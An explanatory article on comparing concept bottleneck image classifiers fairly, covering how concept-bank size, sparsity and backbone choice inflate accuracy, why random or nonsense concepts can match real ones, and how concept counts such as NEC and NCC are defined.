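# Equal-capacity controls in comparisons of concept-based classifiers

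## What is a concept-based classifier, and why can its size be mistaken for quality?

A concept-based classifier is a machine-learning model that first scores an input on a list of concepts that people can name, such as "yellow belly" or "bone spur", and then computes the input's class from those scores. The most common form is the concept bottleneck model (CBM), in which the input affects the class only through the scores. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) coined the term and set out the two main attractions. A user can see which concepts produced a decision, and can overwrite a score they disagree with to see how the prediction changes.

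*What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than a hundred works on concept bottleneck models (CBMs). Papers that introduce a new model typically report that it is more accurate than an older one. An equal-capacity control checks this claim by giving the older model the same concept budget, or limit on concepts, as the new one and comparing the two again.

### From photograph to species

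Take a photograph of a goldfinch from CUB, the field's standard test set, which holds 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The backbone $\phi$, a pretrained and usually frozen network, turns the image $x$ into a vector of $d$ numbers, its features:

$$z = \phi(x)$$

A single feature rarely means anything to a person. The concept layer therefore converts $z$ into $K$ concept scores, one for each name in the concept bank, which is the full list of concepts available to the model. In most recent models this layer is just a matrix:

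$$c = W_c\,z$$

The final layer computes a score for every class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction:

$$s = W_F\,c + b_F$$

$W_F$ has one row per species and one column per concept. Training usually pushes most entries to zero, so each species depends on a small part of the bank.

In an invented example of the last step, the photograph scores 2.0 for "yellow belly", 1.5 for "black crown" and −1.0 for "long beak", where a negative score is evidence that the feature is absent. If the weights for goldfinch are 0.8, 0.6 and −0.5, its class score is 1.6 + 0.9 + 0.5 = 3.0. Yellow warbler, with weights 0.9, −0.7 and 0, gets 1.8 − 1.05 = 0.75, so the classifier predicts goldfinch. Each product of score and weight is one concept's contribution, and the list of contributions is the explanation given to the user. If an ornithologist decides that the dark crown is only a shadow and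 changes that score to −1.5, goldfinch drops to 1.2, warbler rises to 2.85, and the prediction changes to yellow warbler.

### The main kinds of model

Koh and colleagues took a standard image network, resized one of its layers to $K$ units, and added a training penalty that ties each unit to one human-annotated concept. For CUB they used 112 attributes and a single linear final layer. They compared three ways of training. The independent version fits the final layer on the true annotations, the sequential version fits it on the predicted scores, and the joint version trains everything at once, so the species labels also shape the concept scores. The joint version misclassified 19.9% of test birds, against 24.0% for the independent version, 24.3% for the sequential one and 17.5% for a standard network. All three CBMs have the same 112 concepts, so the joint version's advantage of about four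 points over the other two cannot come from extra concepts, but may well come from extra species information in each score.

Annotating every training image is expensive. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid it by leaving the backbone frozen and finding one vector $v_i$ in its feature space for each concept. They get the vector either from 50 pairs of example images with and without the concept, or from the concept's name by way of CLIP, a pair of networks that maps images and texts into a shared vector space. The concept score is then a projection:

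$$c_i = \frac{\langle z, v_i\rangle}{\lVert v_i\rVert^2}$$

The label-free CBM (LF-CBM) automates the choice of concepts too. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023) prompted the language model GPT-3 for the important features of each class and filtered out concept names that were too long, near-duplicates of other names or too close to a class name. They then trained $W_c$ so that each concept's scores across the training images follow CLIP's similarity between those images and the concept's name. LF-CBM has become a common baseline. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) keeps most of this recipe but takes its concept labels from an object detector that has to locate the concept in the image.

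All of these models begin with a list of concepts. The alternative is to discover concepts in the backbone first and name them afterwards, and the usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites a feature vector as a few active units from a large learned dictionary. It encodes $z$ into a hidden vector $h$ and decodes $h$ back into an approximation of $z$:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E^\top z), \qquad \hat z = W_D^\top h$$

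ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises

$$\lVert \hat z - z\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h\rVert_1$$

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity in $h$. The hidden vector has far more entries than $z$, but only a few of them are non-zero for any one image. Nothing in this objective guarantees that a unit corresponds to something a person would recognise, though in practice many do.

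*Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) built a CBM of this kind, DN-CBM, on CLIP features. It named each hidden unit with the closest match among 20,000 common English words and fed $h$ directly into a sparse linear classifier. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to any backbone. In its M-CBM, the SAE supplies only the candidate concepts. A multimodal language model names them and labels a sample of images, and those labels are used to train a new concept layer.

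### Two explanations for one gain

A new CBM may beat an old one because it has more concept capacity, meaning that more information can pass through its concepts to the final layer. A model with many mediocre concepts can therefore beat one with fewer but better concepts. Such a win is easily mistaken for evidence of a better representation, meaning concepts that suit the task better or are detected more accurately.

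Published results on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, show how hard it is to separate the effect of a classifier's size from that of its quality. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' post-hoc CBM reaches 52.0% with 170 concepts from a labelled dataset and 60.0% with 527 concepts from a knowledge graph, embedded with CLIP. Oikarinen and colleagues' LF-CBM, on the same CLIP backbone, reaches 65.13% with 824 concepts. (Their table lists lower figures for the post-hoc CBM, 43.20% and 56.00%, which they took from reported results.) Accuracy rises with the number of concepts, but the source of the concepts changes each time too, and LF-CBM also learns to detect them in a different way. Yuksekgonul and colleagues attribute their eight-point gain to a "more expressive" bottleneck, which could mean more concepts or better ones.

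Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* that when the concept layer and the final layer are both linear, they collapse into one linear map, since $W_F W_c z = Wz$ with $W = W_F W_c$. The rank of $W$ is at most $K$, the number of concepts, so a model with 20 concepts can use at most 20 independent directions of the feature space. Adding concepts loosens that limit whatever the concepts mean, which is why even random ones can give high accuracy.

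Knab and colleagues also write that designers can recover lost accuracy by enlarging the concept space or making the predictor more complex, but that doing so makes the classifier less interpretable. According to *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026), existing evaluations often ignore the size of the concept set.

### What "capacity" can mean

The most obvious count is the number of concepts in the bank, which varies widely even within one method. LF-CBM has 128 concepts for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, 211 for CUB and 4,505 for ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes. Oikarinen and colleagues let the bank grow roughly in proportion to the number of classes, since each class adds its own candidate concepts.

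A class may use only a small part of a large concept bank. LF-CBM's final layer has 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class, so a typical ImageNet class uses under 1% of the bank. Srivastava and colleagues based their comparison of models on the average number of non-zero final-layer weights per class, which they called the number of effective concepts (NEC).

The number of weights per class also differs from the number of concepts used per image. De Santis and colleagues give the example of pineapples, which ImageNet shows both peeled and growing in a field. The class may need a rich vocabulary to cover both scenes, but any single photograph needs only part of it. Two models with the same NEC can differ greatly in how many concepts are active, meaning that they have a non-zero score, on a given image. LF-CBM gives nearly every concept a non-zero score on every image, while the hyperbolic model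 in *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) leaves most concepts at zero. The paper names this difference as a possible confound in its own comparison with LF-CBM. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) presents an SAE-based method that keeps all three counts separate. The method starts from a large SAE dictionary, selects a small set of concepts for the task, and then works through that set in order for each image, stopping once the prediction is confident enough.

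Capacity also depends on how much information each concept carries. A score of 0.83 can convey more than a yes or no, and some designs attach a vector to every concept. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers directly on people's yes-or-no annotations of each bird photograph, and the best identified 37.5% of the species correctly. Published accuracies for widely used CBMs exceed 70%. Some of the difference may be legitimate visual detail that a yes or no cannot record, and some may be species information unrelated to the concept's name. Counting concepts cannot separate the effect of a better representation from that of greater capacity, because a better representation also puts more information into each score.

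Finally, a model can have extra unnamed units. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' hybrid version, PCBM-h, adds a second predictor that takes the backbone features directly and corrects the concept-based prediction. On CIFAR-100, with the same 170 labelled concepts, this raises accuracy from 52.0% to 68.0%, close to the 70.1% of an ordinary linear classifier on the same features. Because the number of named concepts is unchanged, the comparison would count as fair if the size of the concept bank were the only control.

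### The backbone is a separate problem

Two models can match on all of these counts and still differ because one starts from better features. The backbone produces these features, so it determines what information any concept layer can use.

Srivastava and colleagues' results on CUB show how much the backbone can affect accuracy. With five non-zero weights per class, VLG-CBM reaches 60.38% on a CLIP backbone and 75.79% on a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, that had already been trained to classify these birds. In the same test, a concept layer with random, untrained weights went from 25.37% to 68.91%. Meaningless concepts on the bird-trained backbone therefore beat trained concepts on the general one, and anyone who compared those two models without considering the backbone would wrongly conclude that the meaningless concepts were better.

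The accuracy of SAE-based models also depends on the backbone. De Santis and colleagues tested DN-CBM on two of CLIP's image networks, with an equal budget of five contributing concepts per decision. Accuracy rose from 46.71% with the ResNet-50 to 60.23% with the ViT-B/16, a transformer, on ImageNet, and from 38.21% to 48.12% on CUB. Tapli and colleagues varied the backbone on a 100-class subset of ImageNet but used CLIP's target concept scores throughout. Accuracy ranged from 89.16% with a ResNet to 95.84% with the newer Perception Encoder.

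Their paper also has this problem in its closing comparison, which sets their method's 92.50% on CIFAR-100 against 65.13% for LF-CBM. Their method used a Perception Encoder, while the LF-CBM figure is its published result on a CLIP ResNet-50. Some of the 27-point difference surely comes from the method, but we can't tell how much from this comparison.

The backbone does not always matter this much. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), the same CBM, retrained for 100 epochs on CUB, scores 70.8% with an Inception backbone and 68.3% with a ResNet-18. Perhaps training on CUB reduces the initial differences between backbones. Still, 2.5 points is as large as many reported gains, so a fair comparison requires fixing the backbone before comparing concept counts.

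### Splitting a gain

Even when the backbones match and only capacity and representation could explain a gain, the gain generally doesn't split cleanly between the two. The following accuracies are invented, and the budget is the number of non-zero weights per class.

| | 5 concepts per class | 30 concepts per class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A (older) | 60% | 65% |
| Model B (newer) | 64% | 66% |

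A paper that compares B at 30 with A at 5 reports a gain of six points. To split it, write $a_M(k)$ for the accuracy of model $M$ at budget $k$ and change one thing at a time. Raising A's budget first and then switching to B gives

$$[a_A(30) - a_A(5)] + [a_B(30) - a_A(30)] = 5 + 1$$

which is five points for capacity and one for representation. Switching to B first and then raising the budget gives

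$$[a_B(5) - a_A(5)] + [a_B(30) - a_B(5)] = 4 + 2$$

which is four points for representation and two for capacity. The same six points are mostly capacity in one order and mostly representation in the other, and the arithmetic is correct both times.

The two splits disagree because the extra concepts add five points to A's score but only two to B's. B already gets most of its performance from its first five concepts. Averaging the two orders gives 3.5 points for capacity and 2.5 for representation, but this hides the most informative fact in the table, which is that B's advantage shrinks as the number of concepts grows.

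Matching the models at a single budget does not get around this. A researcher who matches at 5 finds that B is four points better, and one who matches at 30 finds that it is one point better. Real comparisons can even change sign. In De Santis and colleagues' ImageNet results, LF-CBM beats the ViT version of DN-CBM by 62.20% to 60.23% at five contributing concepts per decision, but loses by 69.08% to 69.98% on the average over six budgets from 5 to 30. (Those two models have different backbones, so the reversal says little about which method is better. It does show that the choice of budget can pick the winner.)

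So a comparison needs each model's full accuracy curve, from a budget of a few concepts to a budget of many. If B's curve stays above A's throughout, a larger budget doesn't explain B's lead, though other kinds of capacity that the budget doesn't measure still might. If the curves meet at the high end, as they nearly do in the table, B's advantage is that it reaches similar accuracy with fewer concepts. If they cross, which model is better depends on how many concepts a person is willing to read.

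## Why do more concepts raise accuracy even when they are meaningless?

A large enough concept bank can give about the same accuracy as one written for the task, even if its concepts are unrelated to the task. In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) found this while looking for ways to shrink concept banks. An earlier method used 50 concepts per class, or 10,000 for the 200 bird species of CUB, which is too many to check by hand.

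One experiment tested how much the wording mattered by replacing GPT-3's visual attributes with phrases of one to five random English words. CLIP scored each photograph on each phrase by cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between the image's vector and the text's), and a linear final layer predicted the species from the scores. With 512 concepts, the random phrases did as well as the attributes. With 256 they did nearly as well, but with 64 their accuracy dropped sharply.

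Another bank combined one to three random colours with the word "wings". These phrases describe birds, but they all resemble each other. They gave lower accuracy than random phrases when the bank was large and higher accuracy when it was small. So variety seems to matter more than relevance in a large bank, and less in a small one.

The choice of concepts also matters a great deal at small budgets. With 32 concepts picked uniformly from GPT-3's attributes, accuracy on CUB was 40.58%. When Yan and colleagues used the species labels to search for a good set of 32, it rose to 60.27%. The same search through attributes written for ImageNet's classes reached 60.41%, so the list doesn't have to be about CUB's species. (ImageNet does include many birds, so those attributes are far from random.)

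The CLIP model in these experiments represents an image as 512 numbers, which is also the bank size at which random phrases caught up. Yan and colleagues conjecture that the text vectors of random phrases are nearly at right angles to each other. Projecting a 512-dimensional vector onto 512 perpendicular directions loses no information, because it describes the same vector with different axes. Any 512 linearly independent directions would also preserve the information. But if the directions are nearly parallel, the final layer needs very large weights to separate them, and ordinary training may never find those weights. That is probably why the "wings" phrases did badly in large numbers.

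### How much random concepts can miss

Srivastava and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem. The backbone gives $d$ features $z$ with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, whose largest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}$ is the variance along the direction in which the features vary most. Take any linear classifier on these features. Its score for one class is

$$f(z) = w^\top z + b$$

Now put a random concept layer in between. Each of the $k$ rows of $W_c$ is a list of $d$ numbers from a standard normal distribution, with no training at all. The final layer receives only $W_c z$, so the most it can do is imitate $f$ with

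$$\tilde f(z) = \tilde w^\top W_c z + \tilde b$$

Let $E(k)$ be the mean squared difference between $f$ and its best imitation, averaged over random draws of $W_c$. Theorem 4.1 of their paper is

$$E(k) \le \begin{cases} \lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \dfrac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w\rVert^2 & k < d\\[2mm] 0 & k \ge d\end{cases}$$

The proof starts by removing the constant terms. A mean square is a variance plus a squared mean, and $\tilde b$ can always make the mean difference zero. Only the variance is left:

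$$(w - W_c^\top \tilde w)^\top\, \Sigma\, (w - W_c^\top \tilde w) \;\le\; \lambda_{\max}\,\lVert w - W_c^\top \tilde w\rVert^2$$

The vector $W_c^\top \tilde w$ is a weighted sum of the $k$ concept directions. As $\tilde w$ varies, these sums fill a $k$-dimensional subspace, and the best choice of $\tilde w$ gives the point in that subspace closest to $w$. The remaining error is the component of $w$ orthogonal to the subspace.

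To find its expected length, note that normally distributed rows have no preferred direction, so the subspace has a random orientation relative to $w$. Rotate the axes so that the subspace coincides with the first $k$ of them. In these coordinates $w$ becomes a vector $v$ of the same length that is equally likely to point anywhere. Every coordinate of $v$ therefore has the same expected square, and since the squares add up to $\lVert w\rVert^2$, each is $\lVert w\rVert^2/d$ on average. The part outside the subspace consists of the last $d-k$ coordinates:

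$$\sum_{i=k+1}^{d} \mathbb{E}\,v_i^2 = \frac{d-k}{d}\,\lVert w\rVert^2 = \left(1-\frac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w\rVert^2$$

Multiplying by $\lambda_{\max}$ gives the bound. (In the paper's appendix, $\lambda_{\max}$ is instead the largest eigenvalue of $\Sigma^{1/2}$, so it appears squared there.) Once $k$ reaches $d$, the random directions span the whole space with probability 1. The final layer can then use the concept layer's pseudoinverse to undo it, $\tilde w = (W_c^{+})^\top w$, and reproduce $f$ exactly. With several classes, the same argument applies to each class score, and the errors add up.

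Suppose the backbone has 1,024 features and $\lambda_{\max}\lVert w\rVert^2 = 4$. With 256 random concepts, the factor $1-k/d$ is 0.75, so the expected squared error is at most 3. With 512 concepts it is at most 2, and with 1,024 it is zero, regardless of what the concepts mean.

The theorem bounds the error in the class scores, not the error rate. A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so moderately wrong scores often leave the top class unchanged. This helps to explain why Yan and colleagues lost so little accuracy with 256 concepts, even though using that many only halves the bound.

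The bound is also pessimistic because it uses the variance of the features' most variable direction for every direction. If $w$ points in a direction with a tenth of that variance, predicting the average score for every image gives an error of $0.1\,\lambda_{\max}\lVert w\rVert^2$ without any concepts, while the bound for 512 random concepts is still $0.5\,\lambda_{\max}\lVert w\rVert^2$.

### Redundant features need fewer concepts

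Backbone features usually overlap a great deal, so the 1,024 numbers for an image may contain far fewer independent pieces of information. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) worked out what this implies for random concepts in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*.

Suppose a backbone has three features and its output is always a multiple of $(1, 2, 2)$. A meaningless concept with weights $(0.5, -1, 0.3)$ gives the vector $(1, 2, 2)$ a score of $0.5 - 2 + 0.6 = -0.9$. If an image scores $-1.8$, its features must be $(2, 4, 4)$. One random concept has recovered all three features, although the theorem's bound for one concept out of three is still two thirds of its maximum.

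In general, assume that all feature vectors lie in an $m$-dimensional subspace of the $d$-dimensional feature space. Then $z = Ut$, where the columns of $U$ are $m$ perpendicular unit vectors and $t$ holds the $m$ numbers that really vary. Let the concept scores be $c = \sigma(W_c z)$, where $W_c$ is random and $\sigma$ is any function that can be inverted, such as tanh, which squeezes each score into the range from −1 to 1. Undoing $\sigma$ gives

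$$\sigma^{-1}(c) = W_c U t$$

The matrix $W_c U$ has $k$ rows and $m$ columns. If $k \ge m$, its columns are linearly independent with probability 1, so its pseudoinverse recovers $t$, and multiplying by $U$ recovers the features:

$$z = U\,(W_c U)^{+}\,\sigma^{-1}(c)$$

A final layer that does this can then apply the backbone's own classifier and give exactly the same predictions. If 1,024 features lie in a 100-dimensional subspace, 100 random concepts are enough. Srivastava and colleagues' bound at 100 concepts is still 90% of its starting value. (Strictly, their theorem excludes such features, because it requires some variance in every direction.)

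Real features won't lie exactly in a flat subspace. Schmalwasser and colleagues also consider a curved $m$-dimensional surface and apply a version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a result about how well random projections preserve distances. The number of random concepts needed is

$$k = O\!\left(\frac{m\,\log(d\,V R\,\tau^{-1}\epsilon^{-1})\,\log(p^{-1})}{\epsilon^2}\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the tolerated relative distortion, $p$ is the probability of failure, $V$ is the surface's volume, $R$ describes how regularly a set of points can cover it, and $1/\tau$ limits its curvature. The count grows in proportion to $m$ but only with the logarithm of $d$. It hides an unknown constant, though, and the $\epsilon^2$ is expensive. For 10% distortion it multiplies $m$ by 100, so the formula can easily give more concepts than there are features. Recovering the features from a curved surface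 may also take a non-linear final layer, which most CBMs don't have. The result makes it plausible that far fewer than $d$ concepts suffice, but it can't predict the number for a particular backbone.

Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore tested it on CIFAR-100. They froze a CLIP ResNet-50, added random concept layers of increasing size, and trained only a linear final layer, with an elastic-net penalty that pushes its weights towards zero. For comparison, they trained post-hoc CBMs, LF-CBMs and VLG-CBMs using concepts from Broden (a labelled image collection), the knowledge graph ConceptNet and a GPT model.

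As the random layer grew, its accuracy approached that of a classifier with no concept layer. The trained models did only marginally better than random layers with the same number of concepts. A separate linear decoder, trained to rebuild the backbone features from the random scores, made smaller errors as the layer grew. This fits the explanation that large random layers are accurate because they preserve the features. The pattern was similar on CUB and CIFAR-10.

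This equal-capacity control matches the size of the concept bank and removes nearly all of the advantage of real concepts, but it doesn't fix the number of concepts each class uses. A sparsity penalty pushes the final layer toward using fewer concepts without setting a limit, so each random layer could still combine a large part of its bank for every class.

### Random strings and Roman law

Tapli and colleagues ran a similar test with concept names that are obviously useless. They built one bank from 2,500 random strings of 5 to 14 letters, such as "psybxtfoxqxlw", and another from words on the Wikipedia page on Roman law. On ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, linear CBMs with either bank exceeded 85% accuracy. The Roman-law bank includes everyday words such as "normal" and "individual" alongside legal terms such as "mancipatio" and "magistrate", but none of them would help a person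 recognise a robin or a slide rule.

A nonsense string such as "psybxtfoxqxlw" can still produce a useful score. The vision-language model (a network like CLIP that compares images with texts) turns the string into a vector like any other text, and the similarity of that vector to an image depends on what the image shows. The concept layer learns to predict those similarities, so its score for the string contains visual information even though nobody could say what the score describes.

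Tapli and colleagues attribute the high accuracy to the "linearity problem", their term for two linear layers collapsing into one. They conclude that the concepts between the layers become mathematically redundant and that the model's behaviour does not depend on them.

The choice of concepts doesn't matter only if the combined map can equal any linear classifier on the features, or at least any good one. This requires enough concepts to span the relevant directions and a final layer that is free to use them all. With a small bank, the map is still linear, but its accuracy depends heavily on which few directions it can use.

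Both concept banks met the size condition, since a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and the banks had 2,500 random strings and 4,751 relevant concepts. It is less clear whether the experiment met the second condition, because the final layer had an elastic-net penalty and the paper doesn't report how many weights were nonzero. The linear CBM reached 87.96% accuracy with relevant concepts, compared with 91.30% for a linear probe, an ordinary linear classifier trained directly on the features. If the collapse were complete, there should be almost no gap. The penalty may explain some of it, and so may visual information that the vision-language model's similarities leave out.

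### What a sparse final layer changes

If the final layer may use only five concepts per class, the combined weights for a class are a mixture of just five concept directions:

$$w_{\text{class}} = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + a_3 v_3 + a_4 v_4 + a_5 v_5$$

With a sparse final layer, the layers still collapse into one matrix, but that matrix can no longer represent every linear classifier. In a space with 1,024 dimensions, the best five of 1,024 random directions capture only about 5% of the squared length of a typical target $w$, by a rough calculation, whereas all 1,024 capture 100%. A concept that distinguishes the class can point much closer to the target than any random direction is likely to, so the content of the concepts starts to matter again.

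Srivastava and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10, a random concept layer came close to the best achievable accuracy when each class had many non-zero weights. As they reduced the number of weights, the random layer's accuracy fell quickly and LF-CBM's fell too, while VLG-CBM's hardly changed. They therefore proposed comparing models at equal NEC.

Their result is compatible with Schmalwasser and colleagues' near-tie between real and random concepts, because the two groups controlled for different things. A random bank is much easier to outperform when each class gets only a few concepts than when the final layer can use most of the bank.

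Random concepts still did well on the bird-trained ResNet-18 even with only five weights per class, probably because the backbone was trained on the same species and separates them so well that almost any small set of directions distinguishes many of them.

The linearity problem also applies less to published LF-CBMs than Tapli and colleagues suggest, because each class uses only 25 to 35 concepts from the bank. That still allows more meaningless concepts than a limit of five would.

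Another way to restrict the final layer is to replace it with a decision tree over the classes, as Wang and Paschke (2026) do in *Concept Flow Models*. The branch probabilities at each branching point depend only on that point's own small set of concepts. The probability of a class is the product of the branch probabilities on the path to it, times a learned correction for that class. Wang and Paschke report that random concepts help the tree less than they help an ordinary CBM.

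The reason may be that each decision in the tree uses only a few concepts. Separating ten classes takes nine two-way splits, so 64 concepts spread evenly would leave about seven per split. Wang and Paschke's method merges some splits, so the actual number is probably a little higher. They report that with meaningful concepts, the tree matches an ordinary CBM on the same budget, so the restriction mostly lowers accuracy when the concepts are random.

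### Does a non-linear layer stop the bypass?

Tapli and colleagues propose a different remedy. They replace the linear concept layer with two layers separated by a ReLU, train this network to predict the vision-language model's concept scores, and keep the final layer linear. They write that this prevents the model from bypassing its concepts by multiplying matrices. The abstract places the new layer after the concept scores, but the method section places it before them.

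The change lowers the model's accuracy, so they add distillation, a training term that rewards the final layer for imitating a linear probe's scores. The four combinations had the following results with relevant concepts on ImageNet100.

| Concept layer | Without distillation | With distillation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 87.96% | 90.37% |
| Non-linear | 82.27% | 85.56% |

On Places365, a set of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, distillation raised the non-linear model's accuracy from 33.64% to 35.44%, still well below the linear probe's 47.33%.

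The main test replaced the relevant concepts with random strings. The linear model's accuracy barely changed, but the non-linear model lost roughly 25 points on ImageNet100, and its results varied more between training runs. So the choice of concepts clearly affects the non-linear model, as Tapli and colleagues wanted.

But a 25-point drop from about 85% still leaves accuracy at about 60%, in a task with 100 classes where guessing gives 1%. A model that depended on the meaning of its concepts should do far worse with random strings, which suggests that much of the bypass remains.

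Nothing in the architecture rules it out, either. For any number $u$,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(u) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-u) = u$$

so a two-layer ReLU network with enough hidden units can copy any linear layer exactly. The subspace argument points the same way, since an invertible function such as tanh doesn't prevent the final layer from recovering the features.

The training target is also a problem, because the concept scores that the network learns to predict are a linear function of the vision-language model's image vector. If the network learned to predict these scores perfectly, the final layer would receive random projections of that vector and, with enough strings, could recover all of it. More accurate predictions would then make the bypass easier. The 25-point drop may occur only because similarities to nonsense strings are hard for the ReLU network to predict. The experiment doesn't separate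 this explanation from a real dependence on meaning.

Distillation may encourage the bypass, since it trains the final layer to reproduce a linear classifier on the backbone features. This is the same function $f$ that random concepts approximate in Srivastava and colleagues' theorem. Tapli and colleagues say that distilled models need more study for leakage. Running a version of the random-string test with and without distillation would be a good start.

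Concept scores can carry extra information about the class. A function that discards information should prevent this more effectively than one that only rescales the scores. A "hard" CBM discards information by passing only a yes or no for each concept to the final layer. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) lists this among the proposed remedies and reports that a new model with binary concepts avoids the problem. The loss in accuracy can be small. In Park's comparison, the standard hard CBM scored 67.26% on CUB and 38.02% on CIFAR-100, against 67.54% and 39.33% for a "soft" CBM, which passes on probabilities.

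Yes-or-no scores reduce how much information each concept can carry, but the number of concepts still needs a limit. Suppose each meaningless concept is scored "yes" when a random projection of the features is positive. The chance that two images get different scores is then the angle between their feature vectors divided by π. With a few thousand such concepts, a classifier could estimate quite well how similar any two images are, and similarity is often enough to find the class.

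### Checking the concept bank before training

Since accuracy can't reveal a useless bank, Tapli and colleagues also suggest examining the bank itself before any training. Their measure assumes that relevant concepts respond selectively, with a few matching an image strongly and the rest hardly at all. They take the 100 highest-scoring concepts for an image, turn the standardised scores $c_j$ into proportions $p_j$, and compute the entropy:

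$$p_j = \frac{e^{c_j}}{\sum_i e^{c_i}}, \qquad H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

Low entropy means a few concepts dominate. The maximum for 100 concepts is $\log 100 \approx 4.61$, reached when all of them score the same. A second version averages the scores over each class first and gives similar results.

The results depend heavily on which vision-language model supplies the scores. SAIL is a newer alternative to CLIP. GPT-3 generated the relevant concepts for ImageNet100 and Places365, and those for CUB are human-annotated attributes.

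| Dataset | Concept bank | Entropy with SAIL | Entropy with CLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet100 | Relevant | 3.660 | 4.479 |
| | Roman law | 4.504 | 4.480 |
| | Random strings | 4.565 | 4.555 |
| CUB | Relevant | 4.305 | 4.456 |
| | Roman law | 4.491 | 4.422 |
| | Random strings | 4.553 | 4.542 |
| Places365 | Relevant | 3.077 | 4.482 |
| | Roman law | 4.505 | 4.472 |
| | Random strings | 4.566 | 4.557 |

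With SAIL, the measure works well on ImageNet100 and Places365. An entropy of 3.660 corresponds to about 39 equally strong concepts out of 100, and 4.504 to about 90. With CLIP, the random strings score worst on every dataset, but the relevant and Roman-law banks are practically tied on ImageNet100, and the Roman-law bank scores better than the relevant one on CUB and Places365. The supplement nevertheless describes the separation as clear and consistent across models.

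Tapli and colleagues also tried using entropy to clean up a concept bank. They mixed 75% CUB attributes with 25% random strings and repeatedly removed the concept whose removal lowered the entropy most. They report that 17.9% of the removed concepts were random strings, compared with 13.7% when they removed concepts at random. The second figure is puzzling because a quarter of the bank was random strings, so random removal should select them about 25% of the time. If the percentages are right, entropy-guided removal also selected fewer random strings than expected by chance. The figures may instead be counts, since the accompanying plot shows the number of strings removed on a scale from 0 to 20.

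## How is the number of concepts counted and made equal?

Two classifiers can have the same number of concepts by one counting method and very different numbers by another. An equal-capacity control therefore requires choosing a counting method, then matching the two models' counts without severely weakening either model. The choice of method and the way the counts are matched can each determine which model performs better.

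### Four counts for one photograph

The invented bird classifier now has three more concepts and a third species. The table gives each concept's score for one photograph and its weight for each class.

| Concept | Score | Goldfinch | Yellow warbler | Crow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yellow belly | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −1.0 |
| black crown | 1.5 | 0.6 | −0.7 | 0.05 |
| long beak | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
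| white wing bar | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| red eye | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| webbed feet | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bank has six concepts. Five are active, since only "red eye" scores zero. In *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024) also leave out any concept that no class uses. That removes "webbed feet" and leaves four.

The number of effective concepts (NEC) depends only on the final layer, so it is the same for every photograph. Srivastava and colleagues divide the number of non-zero weights, written $\lVert W_F\rVert_0$, by the number of classes $C$:

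$$\mathrm{NEC} = \frac{\lVert W_F\rVert_0}{C}$$

Goldfinch has four non-zero weights, warbler three and crow two, so NEC is 9/3 = 3.

De Santis and colleagues start from contributions instead. A concept's absolute contribution to a class is the size of its score times its weight, $u_{k,r} = |c_k\,(W_F)_{rk}|$. For each image and class, sort the contributions from largest to smallest and count how many it takes to reach a fraction $\tau$ of their total. The average over all $N$ images and $C$ classes is the number of contributing concepts (NCC):

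$$\mathrm{NCC}_\tau = \frac{1}{NC}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{r=1}^{C}\min\Big\{\kappa : \sum_{s=1}^{\kappa}u^{(i)}_{(s),r} \ge \tau\sum_{k=1}^{K}u^{(i)}_{k,r}\Big\}$$

Here $K$ is the size of the bank and $u_{(s),r}$ is the $s$-th largest contribution to class $r$. De Santis and colleagues set the coverage threshold $\tau$ to 0.95. The contributions to goldfinch are 1.6, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.02, and it takes the first three to reach 95% of the total. Warbler needs both of its contributions, 1.8 and 1.05. For crow, the 2.0 from "yellow belly" is already 96% of the total, so one concept is enough. NCC for this photograph is (3 + 2 + 1)/3 = 2.

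The same classifier therefore has six, five, three or two concepts, depending on the count.

### What a limit on weights leaves open

ANEC-K is a model's accuracy when NEC is held at K. Srivastava and colleagues report ANEC-5, reasoning that a person can inspect five concepts without much effort. They also report ANEC-avg, the mean accuracy at NEC values of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. NEC is an average over classes. When they trained VLG-CBM to NEC 5 on CUB and on the scene dataset Places365, most classes had around five non-zero weights, but a few had more.

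A model with a small NEC can still have a large vocabulary and use many concepts for each image. With 200 bird species, an NEC of 5 allows 1,000 non-zero weights, enough to use every concept in many concept banks several times. Schrodi and colleagues found that LF-CBM, despite its sparse final layer, used an average of 4,238 of its 4,521 concepts for each ImageNet photograph and almost all 212 on CUB. LF-CBM's concept scores are almost never exactly zero, so a concept goes unused only when its weight is zero for every class. Their own model, UCBM, used 21 of 3,000 concepts per ImageNet photograph.

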